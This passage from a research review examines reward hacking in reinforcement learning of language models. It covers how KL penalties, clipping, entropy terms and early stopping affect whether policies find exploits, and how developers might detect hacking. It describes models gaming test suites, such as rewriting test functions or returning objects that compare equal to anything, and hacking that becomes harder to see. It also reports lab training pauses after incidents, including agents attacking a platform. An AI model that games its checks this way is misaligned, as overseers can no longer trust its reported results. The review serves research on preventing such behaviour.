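| Token entropy | 16.6 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| Probability disparity | 15.0 | 13.3 | 15.9 | 14.1 |

Judging by response length, the penalty somewhat slowed the collapse with self-certainty. Responses were about 1,460 tokens long at step 80 with the penalty, but had already dropped below 1,000 by step 90 without it. The penalty's apparent benefit is largest for this measure, but that comparison is misleading because the unpenalized run lasted 200 steps and the penalized one only 80. The penalty slightly raised the final score for two of the other three measures and lowered it for the third.

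These results favour the sceptics. On every measure, the unpenalized run's peak score was higher than the penalized run's final score, so stopping at the right moment would have worked better than a β of 0.005. The penalty did not consistently raise the peak either. However, the experiment tested only one weak penalty, and ordinary training on test results did not collapse in this way even with β at zero.

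### Why a penalty has helped elsewhere

A KL penalty did limit the damage in some earlier experiments, including those where a small language model judged mathematics answers and one where Yoon and colleagues rewarded a model for complying with simple constraints. Both used a β of 0.05. No experiment has varied all the relevant conditions together, so explaining the difference requires comparing results across studies.

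The value of β matters within a task. Yoon and colleagues saw quality fall at 0.001 but not at 0.05, and the Olmo models hacked sooner at lower values. But β alone is unlikely to explain why a penalty helped in one task and failed in another. The successful value of 0.05 is only two and a half times the highest value in UK AISI's main experiment, and nothing in the formula suggests a threshold between them.

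The exploit's probability under the reference model probably matters more. The clearest evidence is the GPT-OSS runs, which learned to hack only when the prompt described the weaknesses. The reference model receives the same prompt as the policy, so a description that makes the policy more likely to hack should also raise the hack's probability under the reference model. This would weaken the KL penalty where the prompt mentions an exploit. UK AISI's measurements before reinforcement learning also support this explanation. Without a description in the prompt, the base models never hacked and the document-trained models did so very rarely. The weaker penalty is still an inference, because the runs that relied on documents alone had no penalty to compare. It also can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B started with very few hacks and no description of the loophole.

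The amount of text that an exploit changes may also help explain the contrast. Suppose a policy fools a judge model with 300 tokens of near-gibberish, at a divergence of 2 nats per token. With β at 0.05, the penalty averaged over those tokens is 0.1, which could outweigh a small gain in the judge's score. An exploit in code may need only one choice that the reference model makes once in a thousand times. That choice adds 6.9 nats, so the penalty averaged over 300 tokens is about 0.001, and the gain is the full reward for passing. If this reasoning is right, a KL penalty is much better at preventing gibberish than at preventing a short, effective trick. No study has tested this by comparing exploits of different lengths.

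Two studies give more direct evidence that task difficulty matters. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking after they moved to harder problems, and Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduced it, with or without a monitor. The rewards in the second study show why. A hack earned 3.5 points. When hacking began to rise sharply, the model was solving about 35 percent of problems, so an honest attempt earned about 1.55 points on average, including half a point for code that ran. If the model could solve 90 percent of them, an honest attempt would average 3.2 points, and the model would have little to gain by hacking.

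UK AISI's follow-up used problems that the models solved less than 2 percent of the time. This is close to the worst case for a KL penalty, as with the harder problem in the previous section's example. A fairer test would use problems that the model can sometimes solve, vary β over a much wider range, and compare each run with an unpenalized run stopped at the same divergence.

Even without that test, the Olmo results suggest one difference between early stopping and the KL penalty. Stopping an unpenalized run before hacking took hold would have produced few hacks, without a penalty influencing the reasoning. Training with a β of 0.02 still reached a similar rate of hacking and made it harder to see.

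## Whether clipping, small steps and entropy terms restrain exploitation or help find it

A policy cannot learn an exploit until it has sampled one. Clipping, update size and entropy control affect how often a policy samples unusual responses and how quickly it settles on those that pass. A setting that keeps the policy from settling on one exploit can therefore help it find another.

### Entropy collapse

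Without a countermeasure, a reasoning model's entropy usually falls close to zero early in RLVR. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. The last two thirds of training added less than 7 percent of the gain.

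This formula fitted the runs closely:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

*R* is accuracy on validation problems, *H* is the average entropy per token, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the training data. If *a* is 20 points and *b* is 60, accuracy is 23.6 percent at an entropy of 0.6, 37.9 percent at 0.1, and reaches its maximum of 40 percent at zero entropy. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one point.

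Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy trades entropy for accuracy until its entropy runs out, but they add that other groups have seen different patterns with other models and data. They also chose verifiable tasks to avoid reward hacking, so their fit doesn't cover verifiers that can be exploited. With an exploitable test suite, a policy could trade its entropy for hacks instead of accuracy.

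Entropy falls because the responses a model already favours tend to be the ones that pass. To a first approximation, an update changes entropy by −η times the covariance between a response's log-probability and its advantage, where η is the step size. Suppose a policy produces one response with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. If only the common response passes, the advantages are +0.5 and −2, the covariance is 0.55 and entropy falls. If only the rare one passes instead, the covariance is −0.55 and entropy rises. By this formula, a rare hack that starts to earn reward should raise entropy at first, then lower it once the hack becomes the usual response.

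### Why ordinary clipping holds back rare tokens

The usual clipping range speeds up entropy collapse because it limits probability increases more tightly for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. *DAPO* illustrates this with two tokens in accepted responses and ε at 0.2. If a token starts at a probability of 0.01, the objective stops rewarding increases above 0.012 in that round. A token at 0.9 has a cap of 1.08, above the maximum possible probability, so it can rise to 0.999 without restriction. A token at 0.5 can gain 0.1, which is 50 times as much as the token at 0.01.

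The recipe's remedy, called *clip-higher*, raises the upper limit and keeps the lower one unchanged. With an upper limit of 0.28, a common choice, the token with probability 0.01 can reach 0.0128. Adly and colleagues used this value for their medical model and found they had to tune it carefully to keep training stable.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, with random rewards, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. The same pattern appeared in ordinary training on mathematics, where tuning the limits prevented entropy collapse and made the policy more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts.

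### Entropy bonuses and covariance controls

Developers can also reward entropy directly, but the right strength is hard to find. When Cui and colleagues added an entropy bonus, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy grow out of control. At 0.005 entropy stayed steady, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. A KL penalty against the reference model also kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy.

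*TRE* (2026) attributes such failures to the size of a language model's vocabulary. An entropy bonus flattens the distribution, which shifts probability to a vast number of tokens that make no sense in context. If 0.1 percent of the probability at each token goes to choices that ruin the reasoning, a 1,000-token response avoids them all 37 percent of the time, and an 8,000-token response 0.03 percent of the time. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares several methods, including an adaptive bonus whose coefficient changes during training to keep entropy above a chosen level, such as the model's entropy before training.

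Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens that contribute most to the collapse. They give each token a covariance value, which is the difference between its log-probability and the batch average, multiplied by the same difference for its advantage. At the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the average value was 0.003, but the top 0.02 percent of tokens averaged 5.65. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens, about 2 in 10,000 of all tokens, out of the policy update. KL-Cov instead applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest values, based on their divergence from the policy that generated the responses rather than from the reference model.

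The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher (0.28) | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. Clip-higher helped early on but later became unstable.

A rough calculation suggests that these methods work largely by keeping training from eliminating unusual choices in failed responses. In a group of eight responses, no advantage can exceed 2.65. If the average log-probability is −0.5, even a token the policy is certain of is only 0.5 above the average, so its covariance value cannot exceed about 1.3. Values above 5 must come from rare tokens in rejected responses. Some of these tokens will be part of good ideas in responses that failed for other reasons,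 but a failed attempt to tamper with a test would get the same protection.

High entropy is not a reliable sign of good training. Cui and colleagues found no relation between the entropy level they imposed and accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) later compared methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that none ranked first at both sizes on every measure. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, and its 7B model still solved 71.0 percent of MATH500, against 77.2 percent for DAPO. The 7B run with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 percent to 0.2 percent between steps 3,600 and 4,000, as its responses reached the length limit without giving a final answer.

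### How higher entropy affects hacks

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference gives every possible response the same probability. It therefore pulls the policy towards spreading probability evenly over all accepted responses, correct or not.

An entropy bonus is useful against a policy that has settled on an exploit but harmful to one that has settled on correct solutions. Suppose the verifier accepts two programs for a prompt, one correct and one a hack, and the policy always writes one or the other. The bonus pulls the probability of the hack towards 50 percent, with equal force whether it starts at 99 percent or 1 percent.

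Keeping the policy varied also has limited benefit when the verifier accepts both the hack and the correct program. Both get the same reward, so sampling the correct program more often doesn't train the policy to favor it. Variety helps more when a hack works on only some prompts. A policy that still writes correct solutions can get reward where the hack fails, and the resulting updates may also make correct solutions more likely on other prompts.

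### How soon a rare hack appears

If a hack has probability *p* in each response, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,024 responses per step, 80 steps produce 81,920 responses. The second column of the table gives the chance that the hack appears at least once among them.

The other columns give estimates of how many steps the hack takes to make up half of all responses. The estimates assume that the hack works on every prompt and depends on a single token, that each step in which it appears raises its probability by the full amount the upper clipping limit allows, and that nothing lowers that probability.

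| Initial probability of the hack | Chance of appearing within 80 steps | Steps to reach half, upper limit 0.2 | Steps to reach half, upper limit 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | above 99.9% | 87 | 65 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 56% | 610 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8% | 5,900 | 4,500 |

For the rarest hack, nearly all of this time passes before the policy samples it again. Clipping restrains such a hack because one success can raise its probability by only a fifth. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.28 shortens the wait by about a quarter. The limit has no effect if training makes only one update per batch. It also slows the spread of a rare correct solution just as much.

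The length of the run matters more than the clipping range for finding a hack. The 5.3 million responses in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would have a 99.5 percent chance of including a hack with a one-in-a-million probability per response. Entropy collapse reduces the chance of finding a hack. If the policy narrows early and the hack's probability drops from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, the chance of finding it in the next 80 steps drops from 56 to 8 percent.

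Sampling temperature strongly affects these odds. Suppose a hack depends on one choice between two tokens and has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 at temperature 1.0. Raising the temperature to 1.2 increases the probability to 1 in 100,000. Lowering it to 0.8 reduces the probability to about 1 in 30 million, which leaves a 0.3 percent chance of finding the hack within 80 steps.

### Exploration settings in UK AISI's runs

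UK AISI's experiments provide the most direct sign that exploration settings can determine whether a model learns to hack. In some runs, models knew of the exploits only from training documents. To get these models to learn to hack, Golechha and colleagues had to use a higher upper clipping limit and more responses per prompt than when the prompt described the exploits. Even then, only the Olmo models learned to hack.

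Under GRPO, sampling more responses per prompt strengthens the expected push towards a rare hack. If the hack is the only response in its group that passes, its advantage is 2.65 in a group of 8 and 7.94 in a group of 64. Each response counts for an eighth as much in the larger group's average, but the larger group is eight times as likely to contain the hack. These two changes cancel, so the expected push triples with the advantage.

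These runs also skipped groups in which every response had the same reward. Ignoring the small reward for format, the only groups left on problems the model cannot solve are those in which some response hacked the tests, so the hack accounts for a much larger part of each update.

Golechha and colleagues changed both settings at once and set β to zero, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed or whether a KL penalty would have offset them. The GPT-OSS models' failure shows that these settings may not be enough. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, notes that a policy can exploit a verifier's error only if it can produce a response that triggers the error.

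Recipes meant to improve reasoning often use clip-higher and large groups. A developer who adopts these settings to find rare correct solutions also makes rare hacks easier to find.

### Clipping when the reward is random

Clipping may also strengthen habits unrelated to the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The model also began to reason by writing code, without running it, in over 90 percent of its responses, up from 65 percent. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

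Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Random rewards raise the probability of any response as often as they lower it, so without clipping the changes should cancel on average. The upper clipping limit stops increases sooner for rare tokens than for common ones, which leaves a net drift towards what the model already does. This model already wrote code often, and its responses with code happened to be correct more often.

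Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. When they repeated the training with and without clipping, accuracy often rose without it and sometimes fell with it, so the gain does not seem to require clipping. They also calculate that, in their set-up, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, partly because clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens.

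The runs are stronger evidence than the calculation, because the calculation compares average sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the ordinary part changes direction each time, so it largely cancels out over many steps. A much smaller correction that always points the same way could still add up.

Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell during training with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds, so neither a fall nor a rise in entropy explains the gains. Clipping also kept training stable. Without it, the accuracy of a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but the model's gradients exploded at around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply.

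Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to models that are already strong. They measure damage as the advantage that correct responses should have received but did not. In a group of 16 with 12 correct responses, correct rewards would give those 12 a combined advantage of 3, before division by the standard deviation. The expected damage from random rewards is also 3, so the combined advantage of those 12 averages zero. This can account for steadier training in strong models, but not for the rise in accuracy.

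Contamination is another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. The review leaves the question open.

If clipping does favour common responses, it would hold back exploits that are rare at the start and help those that are already common. Whether a common habit is harmful also depends on the task. Qwen's habit of writing code without running it accompanied higher scores here, but a similar habit almost wiped out accuracy in the decimal arithmetic experiment described earlier.

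### Experiments that measure exploitation directly

Few experiments vary these settings and measure hacking itself. The broadest, in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), trained policies in simulated systems of rules with penalties such as content removal or account suspension. One measure was how many loopholes the policy found out of those that real amendments had closed. Lowering the sampling temperature reduced this search most consistently, which fits the discovery arithmetic, but even at aggressive settings the policies found a substantial share of the loopholes. An entropy term and a KL penalty made only a marginal difference.

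*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether more exploration would lead a model away from an exploit. The model moved around small grid worlds, one of which offered a high-reward but unsafe shortcut. When a prompt encouraged exploration, the model took longer to settle on the shortcut but still did. Entropy bonuses were either too weak to matter or strong enough to destabilize training. The paper suggests that an entropy bonus varies individual tokens, whereas the model would have had to commit to a different plan for many steps to avoid the shortcut.

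This may also limit how much an entropy bonus helps a model discover hacks. An exploit that needs only one unusual token should become easier to find, but one that needs 20 coherent lines of code may not, because the randomness that helps the model start it can also cause errors in later lines.

Some evidence suggests that smaller updates help restrain exploitation. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, a shared hack grew slightly at the original learning rate and much more when the rate was tripled. Jin and colleagues rewarded a coding model for its own confidence. When the reward was low token entropy, making three passes over each batch of responses instead of one made the outcome substantially worse. More passes move the policy further before it generates new responses. In the same set-up, changing the number of responses per prompt between 8, 12 and 16 changed how training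 failed. Because the reward in that experiment measured how narrow the policy had become, the results may not carry over to rewards based on test suites.

No published experiment appears to have varied only the upper clipping limit in a coding task with a known loophole and counted the hacks. UK AISI's environment would suit such a test, particularly with the document-trained Olmo models, which start with a very low rate of hacking. Training them at limits of 0.2 and 0.28, with the same number of responses per prompt, would show whether clip-higher was needed for the hacks to spread. Repeating the runs on a version of the task without the loophole would show how much the lower limit reduces ordinary learning.

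## Whether developers can tell when to stop

In several of the earlier comparisons, early stopping did at least as well as a KL penalty. But the researchers found the best stopping point using the true reward, which a developer usually cannot see during training. The proxy reward often keeps rising past that point, and Moya and colleagues proved that developers cannot detect hacks from the training record alone.

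A developer can fix the number of steps before training, stop when some measurement changes, or finish the run and go back to an earlier checkpoint. A fixed number of steps relies on experience from earlier runs. Stopping on a measurement works only if the measurement changes when the true reward does, and choosing a checkpoint afterwards requires an evaluation that ranks the checkpoints correctly. All three methods also assume that the run passed through a point worth stopping at.

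### Whether useful skill comes before hacking

A good stopping point exists if the model learns to solve problems before it learns to hack. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found roughly this order in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model against an incomplete test suite with three loopholes and scored its programs with the complete suite. The true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy pass rate rose to 0.86. Stopping at the peak would have given about four times the final true score.

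The two stages overlapped on individual problems, however. On one problem, the model actually sorted a list at step 20, but by step 40 it returned an object that compares as equal to anything. The average curve peaks at the step where losses on some problems begin to outweigh gains on others. An earlier sign of decline appeared before the hacks took over, when programs that passed the incomplete suite but only part of the complete one became more common. A monitor that checked only for the three loopholes would therefore have reacted late.

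Other models start hacking before they have learned anything useful. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small models that tried from the first step to rewrite the test function. At around steps 10 to 25 they switched to honest attempts but solved few of the problems, and then they returned to rewriting the tests with a more effective strategy. Stopping early would have preserved little skill, and a developer who saw the hacking decline at step 20 might have concluded that it was over.

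In some runs, the true reward never falls. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the worked examples before reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward levelled off at about 0.78. The true reward can also hold steady while hacking spreads, if the model hacks only the problems it would otherwise fail. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems and learns to hack 50 of the other 60. The proxy reward rises from 40 to 90 percent, and hacks make up 56 percent of the rewarded answers, but the true reward remains at 40 percent. Stopping early would preserve no correct answers, though it would avoid teaching the model to hack.

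### Budgets fixed in advance

In the second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers set a fixed budget for preference-based rewards, using them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps to avoid reward hacking. As evidence of the problem, they report that during training with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

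This budget applied only to the learned reward models, not to the rule-based rewards for reasoning. The case therefore supports DeepSeek's distrust of learned rewards but doesn't show how long to train against a test suite. Codeforces is also an indirect measure here because it tests a skill the helpfulness model was not meant to score.

A budget based on earlier runs works only if the next run behaves like them. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, examined this with 325 training runs of small Qwen3 models on programming problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. For each of eight recipes, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times and used the median onset in five runs to predict the median in the other five.

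The predicted onset was off by 23.5 percent on average, even though the runs of each recipe differed only in their random seeds. For a recipe with a median onset at step 200, that would be an error of 47 steps. One recipe with a low learning rate had zero error, probably because its runs never reached the onset and were all recorded as reaching it at the final step. Without that recipe, the average error is 27 percent.

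Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts the onset without training the target model. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. It repeatedly samples responses and updates these probabilities using effects learned from real runs, including how a success on one prompt changes responses to others. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11.3 percent.

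Half of all runs reach the onset of hacking before the median step, so a cautious developer needs to know about the early onsets more than the median. Deng and colleagues therefore also predicted the step by which a fifth of the runs would have reached the onset. When overestimates were penalized more than underestimates, the simulator's loss was 7.9 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for the five real runs, so most of the simulator's advantage disappeared. Half of the responses are already hacks by the onset, so a sensible budget would have to end some way before it.

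Training choices can change when hacking takes over. Sampling more responses per prompt brought the onset forward, as did putting easy problems first. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four other prompt orders and tested them in real training. The onset came 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy before the onset was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. A later onset gives the model more time to learn, which may help developers more than a better prediction of when to stop. But fitting the simulator requires a reliable count of hacks in the reference runs, so the simulator can help only with loopholes the developer already knows how to detect.

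### Signals during training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) offers the most detailed evidence on measurements that could trigger a stop. It studies training with rubrics, which extend RLVR to questions without a single right answer. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, and a verifier model marks each one as met or unmet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. They then had three frontier models grade the responses against the same rubrics.

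In one study, three frontier models rechecked the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met, at intervals of 25 training steps. With the weak verifier, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward did not reveal this decline, because it was highest at or near the end of every run.

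Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for a signal that needs no outside judges. Their diagnostic, the *self-internalization gap*, works as follows:

1. The policy writes ten responses to each question with the rubric in its system prompt.
2. The same policy computes the average log-probability per token of each response, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it.
3. The gap is the second value minus the first, averaged over all the responses.

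If a response has an average log-probability of −0.8 with the rubric and −1.0 without it, the gap is −0.2. A gap closer to zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric.

The gap followed the frontier models' scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. Its peak came within 100 steps of theirs in all four runs. An error of 100 steps is large for a run that peaks at step 200, though the slow decline on HealthBench suggests it would do little harm. A developer also has to train past the peak to recognize it and then return to a saved checkpoint. Each setting had only one training run.

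The diagnostic cannot detect a problem with the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept improving until the end. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, so adding material was an easy way to raise the score.

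It is unclear whether the method would work for code. The closest equivalent would be to put the tests in the prompt, but a model that can see incomplete tests may write programs just to pass them. A smaller gap could then mean the policy had learned to hack.

Beigi and colleagues propose a warning sign that is closer to test-suite training. At each checkpoint, they asked the policy whether a given program was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how to exploit any difference between the two. Two judge models scored the answers. The policy improved first at assessing correctness, then at predicting test results, and then at reasoning about exploits, all before hacking became sustained. Some checkpoints scored high on these questions while showing little visible hacking, and heavy hacking followed.

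Such a signal could help a developer stop before the damage, but it measures what the model can do, and a capable model may understand a loophole without using it. Stopping does not remove the ability. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests, visible hacking fell but the scores stayed high, and hacking returned quickly once they restored the incomplete tests. A developer who pauses and then resumes training without fixing the tests should expect hacking to return quickly as well.

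The most direct signal comes from regularly evaluating the model with a stricter check than the training verifier. *EvalStop* (2026) tested how often to run these evaluations, using a generated workload of RLHF jobs, some of which hacked the reward. Stopping based on the results saved 24 percent of the planned computation when evaluations ran after every 5 percent of training, but less than 1 percent when they ran after every 30 percent. Training loss alone could not distinguish jobs that hacked the reward from those that did not, because it never rose in either. In a real run, the stopping rule's usefulness would depend on how well the evaluation detected reward hacking.

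Other signals have similar limits. A rising gradient norm accompanied hacking in one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires an estimate of the proxy's error from outside the training run. Wong and colleagues' models learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps, so an evaluation every 100 steps could have missed the change.

### Auditing the verifier before training

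A developer can also examine the verifier before training and decide how much to trust it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested this on a task in which the model cites some of a request's ten features to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked it. A program works out which features actually determined the decision, so the researchers could compute the exact true reward for every explanation while training against a flawed verifier.

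One such verifier rewarded explanations that cited enough features to determine the decision, without penalizing irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite almost everything. If three features are relevant and an explanation cites those three plus five others, this verifier gives full marks. The true reward, which combines the share of cited features that are relevant (3/8) with the share of relevant features cited (3/3), is 0.55. After 150 steps, the proxy reward was 0.940 and the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

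Early stopping could have limited this fall, but training on the exact reward raised the average score to 0.871. Going back to the starting model would have recovered 0.064 of the total shortfall of 0.204, and recovering the other 0.140 required a better verifier.

For the audit, the researchers wrote explanations of known quality, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones, and compared them in pairs. The *selection error* is the probability that the verifier scores the worse explanation higher, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether the verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. The table shows the selection errors and the true reward after training, with two values where the researchers trained twice.

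| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Rewards only coverage of relevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Misreads 15 percent of citations at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | Weaker learning signal |
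| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 | Almost no learning |

The fourth and fifth verifiers have similar selection errors. The one that rewarded coverage scored explanations too generously, and the model exploited it, while the one that misread citations scored explanations too harshly and mostly wasted the training signal. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend erring on the harsh side if a developer has to choose.

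With the last verifier, a developer can tell from the training record when to stop, without knowing the true reward. Every response soon stated the right decision, so all of them earned the same score and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Continuing wastes computation and can do harm, since in a later run with this kind of verifier the true reward ended 0.094 below that of a run on the exact reward.

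The audit predicts the kind of failure better than its size, and it doesn't predict when it will occur. In ten runs on a second implementation, the padding verifier reduced true reward by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original runs. The audit also covers only the errors its designers include. For a test suite, they would need programs with known defects, and the policy might find an exploit that none of those programs represents. Zhang's method of sampling programs from the model before training covers mistakes the model already makes, so the two checks would complement each other.

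### Choosing a checkpoint afterwards

Developers who go back to an earlier checkpoint don't have to recognize the peak as it happens, but the evaluation they use to select that checkpoint can't also provide an unbiased estimate of its quality. This problem affects *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026), in which Adnan, Srun and Kuhn trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to name the type of security weakness in a piece of Python code. The reward was higher when the predicted type was closer to the correct one in a standard hierarchy.

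The table shows the total penalty on SVEN, the test benchmark, for four settings with the same training data. Lower is better, and the untrained model scored 753.2.

| Responses per prompt | β | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04 | 614.1 | – | 609.7 | 624.1 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 584.3 | – | 571.4 | – |
| 16 | 0.04 | 570.1 | – | 708.2 | – |
| 16 | 0.02 | 546.2 | 543.1 | 642.1 | – |

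With 16 responses per prompt, four epochs were clearly too many and scores declined, while with 8 they had hardly changed by then. The larger β did not prevent the decline. These are single runs. Adnan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, and it is not evidence of hacking because the reward compares each prediction with a known label, but developers face the same question of when to stop.

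One paper reports setting aside no validation data and choosing the best epoch by its score on SVEN. It acknowledges that the resulting 27.9 percent improvement is an optimistic estimate. A configuration designed without using test results improved by 8.3 percent. Selection does not explain the whole difference, because the configuration with the larger improvement also had more training data.

Random variation in scores makes it harder to choose the best checkpoint. When Adnan and colleagues tested the best checkpoint six times with random sampling, its scores had a standard deviation of 26. The 3-point difference between epochs 2 and 3 is therefore negligible, while the 99-point rise at epoch 4 is probably real. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied this much, the highest-scoring one would look about 40 points better than it was.

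The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of problems and report its score on another. If the tests accept some wrong solutions, the evaluation also needs stricter tests or human review, because new problems whose tests have the same gaps would still favour the checkpoint that hacks most. Many of the peak scores in earlier sections came from the same evaluations used to identify the peaks, so they overstate what a developer could achieve by stopping early.

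### Pauses in 2026

Some laboratories interrupted reinforcement learning in 2026 in response to incidents and risk rather than a measured peak in true reward. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. Deng and colleagues cite the post for reports that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) described a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*.
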